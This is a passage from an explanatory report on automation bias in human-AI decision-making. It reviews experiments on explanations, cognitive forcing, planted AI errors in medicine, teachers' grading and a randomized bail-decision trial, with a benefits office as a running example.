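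People working alone judged 82 percent of the beer reviews correctly. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they got 89 percent right, and when an explanation was added they got 88 percent. Teams beat both the person and the AI on all three tasks, so complementarity is possible, but explanations did not reliably increase the gain. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

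The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that earlier explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a line drawn through the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall. The line made no reliable difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding a route is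 hard work but following a line is fairly quick, while written directions ("left, up, right") did not. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

In the benefits office, an officer can quickly check an explanation such as "declared income differs from the March payslip", but not a list of twelve weighted factors. However, the maze explanations worked because the experimenters had put a visible fault in every wrong answer. If the fraud model used an out-of-date address, its explanation could look sound even to an officer who checked it carefully.

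In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten admission questions to 80 science and engineering students, in groups of 20. They picked the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. "Recovery" in the table means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when AI was right | Recovery when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
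|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI-written explanations were associated with better results on both good and bad advice, unlike the explanations in Bansal's beer and admission tasks. The groups were small, and Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Even the best group corrected no more than half of the AI's mistakes.

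The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles. Among 100 students who had to work out the missing panel in a pattern, no kind of explanation reliably helped more than the AI's answer alone. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49 percent after they read or viewed an explanation. Their confidence, however, rose only after the explanation. Staff might therefore say that explanations make them surer of their decisions even when their accuracy has not improved, so an office could not judge accuracy by asking them.

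Automation bias is only one possible reason that agreement was so much higher than recovery. A student can agree with the AI by copying its answer but has to solve the problem to recover from its error, and the researchers deliberately chose hard problems. Students without the AI solved only 24.6 percent of the visual puzzles. Those who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent of its errors, so a low recovery rate there doesn't show that the AI misled them. The experiment with admission questions had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors the AI caused.

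### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such rules. People had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

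On those meals, people without the AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. The figure was 8 percent for people who saw the AI's suggestion with an ordinary explanation and 27 percent for people under a forcing rule. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. It also reduced agreement with the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 percent.

Across all the meals, however, people picked the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57 percent) as with explanations alone (56 percent). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72 to 67 percent on the meals where the AI was right. Whether the rule improves overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI errs. On these rough figures, the gain and the loss cancel out when the AI is wrong about one time in five. An office whose model is wrong one time in twenty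 would lose accuracy by adopting the rule, though it might accept that if following bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted the interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs. Cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others when the task was to choose both the ingredient and its best substitute, but the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone. All these participants were crowd workers, and cognitive forcing failed in an experiment with physicians.

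### Giving up "I don't know"

An officer who is unsure about a claim can hold it and ask for more evidence. An experiment that makes people choose an answer cannot show whether AI advice makes them less willing to hold off. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer in five online experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and picked details that their language model almost always got wrong.

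In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent of the time. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers ran the experiment again with stored wrong answers. This time, people without the AI declined 44 percent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3 percent of the time.

The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know". One experiment stated these terms once and asked people how confident they were. Another repeated the terms with every question. The last also repeated them, but showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

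| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Terms stated once | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Terms repeated | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Terms repeated | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI answer automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

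When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers by more than half, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. People with the AI were also more confident in this condition, averaging 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30 for people working alone.

Putting money at stake helped only a little. When the payment terms appeared with every question, people asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors. Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI access to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign that it did. Even so, people who had the AI and money at stake answered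 about three-quarters of the questions wrongly. They lost about six cents a question, though they could have lost nothing by declining every time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Several newer models the researchers checked were often right on five of the six questions, so a person used to such models had some reason to trust the answer. The experiments also don't show how often people would decline if the AI were usually right. An office could learn something about this from its own files by comparing how often officers asked claimants for more evidence before and after the fraud score arrived.

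### Players who know their AI

People who know both the subject and the AI can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players, who took part mainly for the competition. The players formed nine teams and picked AI partners from 16 systems, learning which were good as they played. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI partners' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

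The teams' first answers were right 43 percent of the time, and their final answers 82 percent. A randomly chosen AI partner was right 59 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the human players but always knew which AI partner to believe would have been right 78 percent of the time.

Gor and colleagues report that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Teams failed to adopt an available correct AI answer 3.9 percent of the time, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7 percent of the time. The 1.7 percent is a share of all questions the team first answered correctly, including those on which both AI partners agreed with it. The AI partners cannot mislead a team on those questions, so the figure makes over-reliance look rarer than relative self-reliance would.

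Although the averages were low, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time when their first answer was wrong and one AI partner repeated it. When both AI partners agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10 percent of the time. If a benefits office bought a second fraud model as a safeguard, officers who had misjudged a claim might still not correct their mistake, because one of the models would sometimes agree with them.

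### Pooled results

These experiments differ so much that it is hard to tell how human-AI teams perform in general. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started from 5,126 papers and kept experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put the resulting 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

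People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74 percent of people without it. But teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the outcomes measured, an organization would on average have got better results by leaving the task to whichever was stronger. This comparison is slightly harsh on teams, because picking the higher of two measured scores afterward tends to favor whichever had good luck. It is also irrelevant where the law forbids leaving the decision to the AI, since the organization then needs to know only whether its staff do better with the AI than without it.

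The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One group of researchers ran the same design on several tasks with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 percent right and the team got 69 percent, less than the AI. On bird photographs, people alone got 81 percent and the team got 90 percent, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another likely reason is that a much weaker partner has few correct answers to add, as Guo and colleagues found with hotel reviews.

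The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations when they chose among fixed options, as a benefits officer does. They gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no reliable difference. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the average is weak evidence about that arrangement.

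*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, points out that the overall loss disappears if the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that teams were improving. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces this loss to 0.20.

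For this newer analysis, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a separate AI agent agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions about full papers. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high. The comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone uses only 171 results, because most studies of generative AI didn't measure the AI by itself.

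This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' findings, because an explanation that merely persuades people to follow a stronger AI will raise their scores. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. The researchers treat these links as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

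### Error rates, stakes and practice

In most of the individual experiments, the researchers decided how often the AI would fail. The simulated AI was wrong on 20 percent of the mazes and 25 percent of the meals, and Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that their AI was wrong on 40 percent of them. As in Skitka's flight simulator, the size of any advantage depends on the error rate. The students who read AI-written explanations scored 72.5 percent when the AI scored 60 percent. If they had responded the same way to an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, they would have scored about 87 percent, well below the AI. Their advantage would have disappeared once the AI was right more than about 81 percent of the time.

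People probably would not respond the same way to a better AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. The participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. A tool that works nine times in ten would be worth up to 45 cents a try, and one that works half the time up to 25 cents, so the bids fell much less than the tool's value did. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their own skill. Even so, a test with an unusually poor AI may understate how readily people follow a good one, including when it is wrong.

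Low stakes probably push the results in the other direction. Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a solved maze from one cent to 50 cents and found less over-reliance, which fits the smaller effect of ten-cent stakes on the film questions. An officer has more at stake than a crowd worker, but those stakes don't always reward accuracy. If managers count closed files and rarely check decisions, the officer may have less reason to look for errors than a crowd worker paid 50 cents for each solved maze.

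Most participants also had little time to learn when the AI fails. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the film experiments asked only six questions. Gor's players used their AI partners for longer and got better at choosing between them. When the two partners disagreed, the players picked the right one 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later. But they could see within moments whether an answer had scored. An officer who clears a fraudulent claim may never find out, and so might learn less about the model's errors in years of using it than the trivia players did in an afternoon.

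## Experiments that give professionals wrong advice

Radiologists have years of training, so they may be better at noticing when a computer is wrong than untrained crowd workers guessing at details of a film. Researchers test this with planted errors. They take cases with known answers, deliberately make some of the advice wrong, and count how often professionals follow it.

When researchers wait for an AI to make its own mistakes instead of planting them, the mistakes tend to fall on hard cases, which people also get wrong without help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with an AI's suggestions on screen in only some of them. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same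 wrong diagnosis about 56 percent of the time. The AI also ran in the background of the other consultations, where doctors who never saw its wrong suggestion matched it about 39 percent of the time. Automation bias can account for only the 17-point difference, and even that could be due to chance.

Researchers who plant errors choose which cases get wrong advice. If they choose at random, those cases are on average no harder than the rest, so a difference in accuracy must come from the advice. Planted errors therefore give the clearest causal estimate of automation bias. These experiments also need a comparison with people working without the aid, as in Skitka's flight simulations, but several of the best-known ones lack it.

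### Mammograms, brain scans and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

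| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points apart in accuracy when the AI's advice was correct, but 26 points apart when it was wrong. With wrong advice, even the very experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases where the AI was right would conclude that its newest radiologists were nearly as good as its most senior ones.

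Nobody in this experiment read mammograms without advice, so the inexperienced radiologists' 60-point fall, like the chess players' losses, combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. The experiment also can't show whether these radiologists were easier to mislead or just worse at reading mammograms.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm on a scan that had none, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times, and the group with intermediate experience went from 18 to 14. All three groups did about equally well without the AI, so the inexperienced readers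 were easier to sway, at least in this very small sample.

In these cases the AI raised a false alarm, but it can also mislead people by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment with radiologists. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists caught fell from 71 to 39 percent. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that many of the omission errors came from a less thorough search. Advice to think harder about suspicious areas would do little to help a radiologist who never looked at the area with the cancer.

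The result also depends on which decision the researchers score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, some trainees chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4 percent of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. Trainees chose a wrong category but the right plan in 4.3 percent of evaluations. Similarly, an officer in the benefits office might write "no sign of fraud" in the file but hold the payment because the score was high, and an auditor who read only the notes would count that as a successful check.

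### Trained doctors and a chatbot

A chatbot explains its answers in fluent prose, which may make its errors harder to spot than a wrong mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in judging a language model's output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

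Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference in the accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points.

The 14-point figure understates the effect of a single error because it averages over all six vignettes, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors could mislead only those participants, so their loss on each flawed vignette was probably nearer 40 points.

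This trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. All the doctors had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped, but they were still quite susceptible to flawed advice afterward.

According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch's suggestions for reducing automation bias include displaying the probability of each AI output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning similar to the first suggestion. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each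 case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might have produced the gain. The researchers call the warning a nudge, but it also gave the doctors new information about how three other models judged the advice. Other models can probably recognize an error that a researcher planted in ChatGPT's answer more easily than one ChatGPT made itself, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. Gor's trivia teams were much more likely to give up a correct answer when both of their AI partners agreed on a wrong one, so a false green light might be worse than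 no light. A hospital considering buying such a warning should test it on the chatbot's own mistakes.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied whether doctors notice when an AI system begins to fail. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. The instructions described the AI as 96 percent accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, each sound and its on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something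 was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the drop, because half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall reliably. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed the AI 42 percent of the time. Anyone who realized the advice was always wrong could have classified every recording correctly by choosing the opposite answer.

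Afterward, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90 percent to zero.

Answering before seeing the advice did not help participants, although it is one of the cognitive forcing rules that reduced over-reliance among Buçinca's crowd workers. In the last of the four blocks, participants who answered first got 52 percent right, and those who saw the advice first got 65 percent. The two groups' trends over the four blocks differed reliably, but scores within each group of 24 varied so widely that the gap in the last block could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the rule had no benefit than that it did harm.

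The participants' confidence may explain this. Those who answered first lost confidence in their initial answers before they lost trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who repeatedly disagreed with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves instead of it. They also think that hospitals and developers, who can follow results across many patients, may be better able than a single doctor to detect a malfunction. They do not dismiss the answer-first rule altogether, since it may help preserve people's diagnostic skills.

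### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for whether human oversight works: the team does better than the AI alone, or it does no worse than the person would unaided. In the first block, the team scored 81 percent and the AI 90 percent, so leaving the decisions to the AI would have given better results. In the other three blocks, the team did better than the AI but worse than participants did unaided, so switching the AI off would have been better.

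Whether a team meets either standard depends heavily on the quality of the AI. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so any correct answer put the team ahead of it, and the team met the first standard by 58 points. A reviewer who merely copies an excellent AI will easily do better than an unaided person, and so meet the second standard, while adding nothing. The benefits officer from the earlier example meets both standards, but only when the AI is working well.

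An organization has to decide what the human reviewer is for. If a hospital wants the reviewer to protect against AI malfunctions, it should compare the doctor-AI team with unaided doctors while the AI is failing. It needs to compare the team with the AI alone, during normal operation, only if it could legally leave the task to the AI.

### Natural errors and time pressure

Researchers who plant errors have to guess what a realistic error looks like. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment, avoided this by using the mistakes of a working AI. Its 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they saw the same images with the AI's estimates. The AI had been trained on only one of the three image collections in the test. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

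The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumor cells for one kind of DNA test. A specimen wrongly judged to be above that line can produce a false negative result and lead to the wrong treatment. The AI's advice brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average. But in 38 of 560 assisted readings, or about 7 percent, participants who had been right without the AI followed its advice and got the answer wrong, while the advice led to a correction in 29.

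The 7 percent rate is close to the 6 to 11 percent in a 2012 review of other medical fields, but it is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assisted readings, so, like the trivia teams' 1.7 percent, it makes over-reliance look rarer than relative self-reliance would. But it may also overstate the AI's effect, because no group repeated the task without the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumor cells vary widely, so some participants would probably have crossed the 25 percent line on a second look even without the AI.

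Half of the readings in each round had a ten-second countdown. Participants abandoned correct answers for wrong advice equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 readings under each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Participants also moved closer to the AI's number when they had to hurry. Nineteen cases per condition is a small sample, and a countdown differs from a long day with too many slides. Still, an auditor who only counts wrong decisions could miss the effect of a heavier workload on the size of the errors.

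### The same mistake from a colleague

People may find it hard to correct a mistake whether a machine or a colleague made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The fair score was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had, then asked them all to grade the exercise themselves.

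When the score was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought they were correcting a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought they were correcting an AI. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points, which made the gap from the fair grade 22 percent larger under the AI label. When the score was too generous, the label made no reliable difference.

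Teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the proposed score was too low, and the extra deference was small compared with the deference they showed to a colleague. The score was three points too low and a checklist on the page revealed the answer, yet teachers who thought a colleague had made the error still fell well short of a full correction on average. Without the colleague group, the experiment would have seemed to show that the AI caused all of the deference. For a benefits office, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. If officers behave like these teachers, they will be slowest to correct the AI when it is unfairly severe.

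It is less certain why teachers let harsh AI grades stand. Goulas and colleagues argue that the teachers thought the AI was competent. But teachers in the study rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, and the researchers asked for these ratings only after the teachers had chosen a grade.

The teachers' extra deference did not vary reliably with years of teaching. It was larger among those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Experience made no difference to the heart-sound results either, but that comparison was weak because nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. In the pathology experiment, participants with longer careers relied less on the AI. Together with the mammogram and brain-scan results, this suggests that experience helps most when people have to recognize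 something in an image. It could hardly help the teachers, who had the right answers in front of them. An auditor should therefore test junior and senior staff separately and not assume that people who are good with technology will be good at checking it.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

Doctors may also follow AI too little, a problem an auditor could miss by reading only about planted errors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave diagnostic vignettes to 50 doctors, some of whom could use GPT-4 and some only conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this literature, gives the scores as 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

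The doctors with GPT-4 therefore scored 16 points lower than the model they were using. That is slightly more than the 14 points doctors lost in the ChatGPT trial when half of the advice was wrong. The comparison is loose because the vignettes and scoring differed, and some of Goh's doctors may have asked the model poor questions instead of rejecting good answers. Still, the losses are similar in size, and experiments with planted errors are designed to find only the loss caused by wrong advice.

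As an AI improves, under-reliance comes to cause more mistakes than over-reliance. Suppose a doctor working alone and an AI are each right on 74 of 100 cases, and their errors are unrelated. Only the AI will be right on about 19 cases and only the doctor on another 19, so rejecting all of the AI's advice would lead to as many mistakes as accepting all of it. If the AI improves to 92, it could correct the doctor on about 24 cases and mislead the doctor on only 6. A doctor who remains equally suspicious of the better AI will now miss more correct answers. In practice the doctor and the AI will often fail on the same hard cases, which lowers both numbers but does not change this pattern.

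In the newer experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors did benefit from AI. They listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with its help and 62.3 percent without it. But the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up, whereas Goh's comparison group could use its normal resources, so part of the 12-point gain may come from having any reference at all. The AI might have done even better alone. According to an essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. That agrees with the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, and with the first block of heart sounds.

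### How far the results carry over to ordinary work

The planted errors were far more common than errors would be in a system worth buying. Among the last 40 mammograms, 30 percent of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and in the ChatGPT trials, half of the recommendations given to the doctors who received errors were wrong. The average harm in ordinary work would be much smaller. If an AI gave wrong advice on 2 percent of mammograms and that advice lowered an inexperienced radiologist's accuracy on them by 60 points, average accuracy across all mammograms would fall by only 1.2 points. But each wrong suggestion might lower accuracy by more than 60 points, because people may check such a reliable AI less carefully. An employer can test this by planting rare errors in live work, provided that no patient or claimant is harmed.

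The mix of cases was artificial too. Half of the heart sounds were abnormal, whereas standard reading in a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes found five cancers per 1,000 women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists who are given more cancers than usual may unconsciously change how readily they report an abnormality. Readers who expect disease may accept a false alarm more easily, but they may also search harder when the AI finds nothing, so an unusual mix could skew the results in either direction.

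Vignettes and isolated recordings also leave out most of what a doctor knows. Schlicker's participants could not examine the patient or check vital signs, so they lacked the outside information that makes a human check most useful. They also had no other patients waiting. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers concentrate too much on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task, and often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a sepsis alert might be correct but come after the doctor has started treatment. An experiment could record perfect reliance on an alert that did nothing for the patient.

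Most of the samples were small, with between 9 and 72 professionals in the medical experiments. The small number of wrong recommendations may be a worse limitation. Each ChatGPT trial's results depend on errors in three vignettes, and if one of those errors was unusually convincing, adding more doctors would not correct for it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is a fair judgment of the exact figures, but the evidence that wrong advice lowers accuracy is stronger, because it did so in several kinds of medical work, including in experiments that compared people's assisted answers with their own unaided ones.

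Evidence from working clinics is harder to compare with these results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than guessing, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison did not use planted errors. Doctors who accepted sound advice could have written much the same notes as doctors who reached their own conclusions, and the result does not show how either group would have responded to a wrong assessment.

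## Randomized trials in courts and clinics

In a field trial, researchers randomize whether a working professional sees the AI's advice on a real case. They plant no errors, so the trial measures the effect of the AI with whatever mistakes it normally makes. The decisions also have real consequences, such as a night in jail. But the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If a benefits office stops a claim and never investigates it, nobody finds out whether the claimant was honest.

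### Bail decisions in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people who have just been arrested appear before a judicial officer, whom most of the published research calls a judge. The judge either releases them on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or sets cash bail, which they must deposit before release. The county wanted to try the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

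From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA in a random half of hearings, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), by Griffin, Danser and colleagues. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, this is the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

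In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the trial's cases. They could calculate the PSA's recommendation for every case, even when the judge never saw it.

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
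| Judge set bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and PSA both chose bail | 149 | 173 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions agreed with the PSA 70 percent of the time when the judge did not see it and about three-quarters of the time when the judge did, so showing the PSA raised agreement by only about 5.6 points. An auditor who had only the right-hand column could mistake all of the agreement for reliance on the PSA. The judge set bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups. The PSA changed who had to pay bail but hardly changed how many people did, so comparing bail rates would have missed its effect.

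### Comparing errors when outcomes are missing

The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone whom the police then arrest for a new crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers can count the first kind of error but not the second, because they never see what a person given cash bail would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

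Ben-Michael and colleagues get around it with the randomization. Because chance decided which hearings had the PSA, both halves should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, in which case the researchers can count them, or needless bail. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of them when the PSA is available, needless bail must have risen by the same amount:

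Change in needless bail = harmless people given signature bonds without the PSA − harmless people given signature bonds with it

(The journal version prints one step of this derivation with the sign reversed. The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) has it right.)

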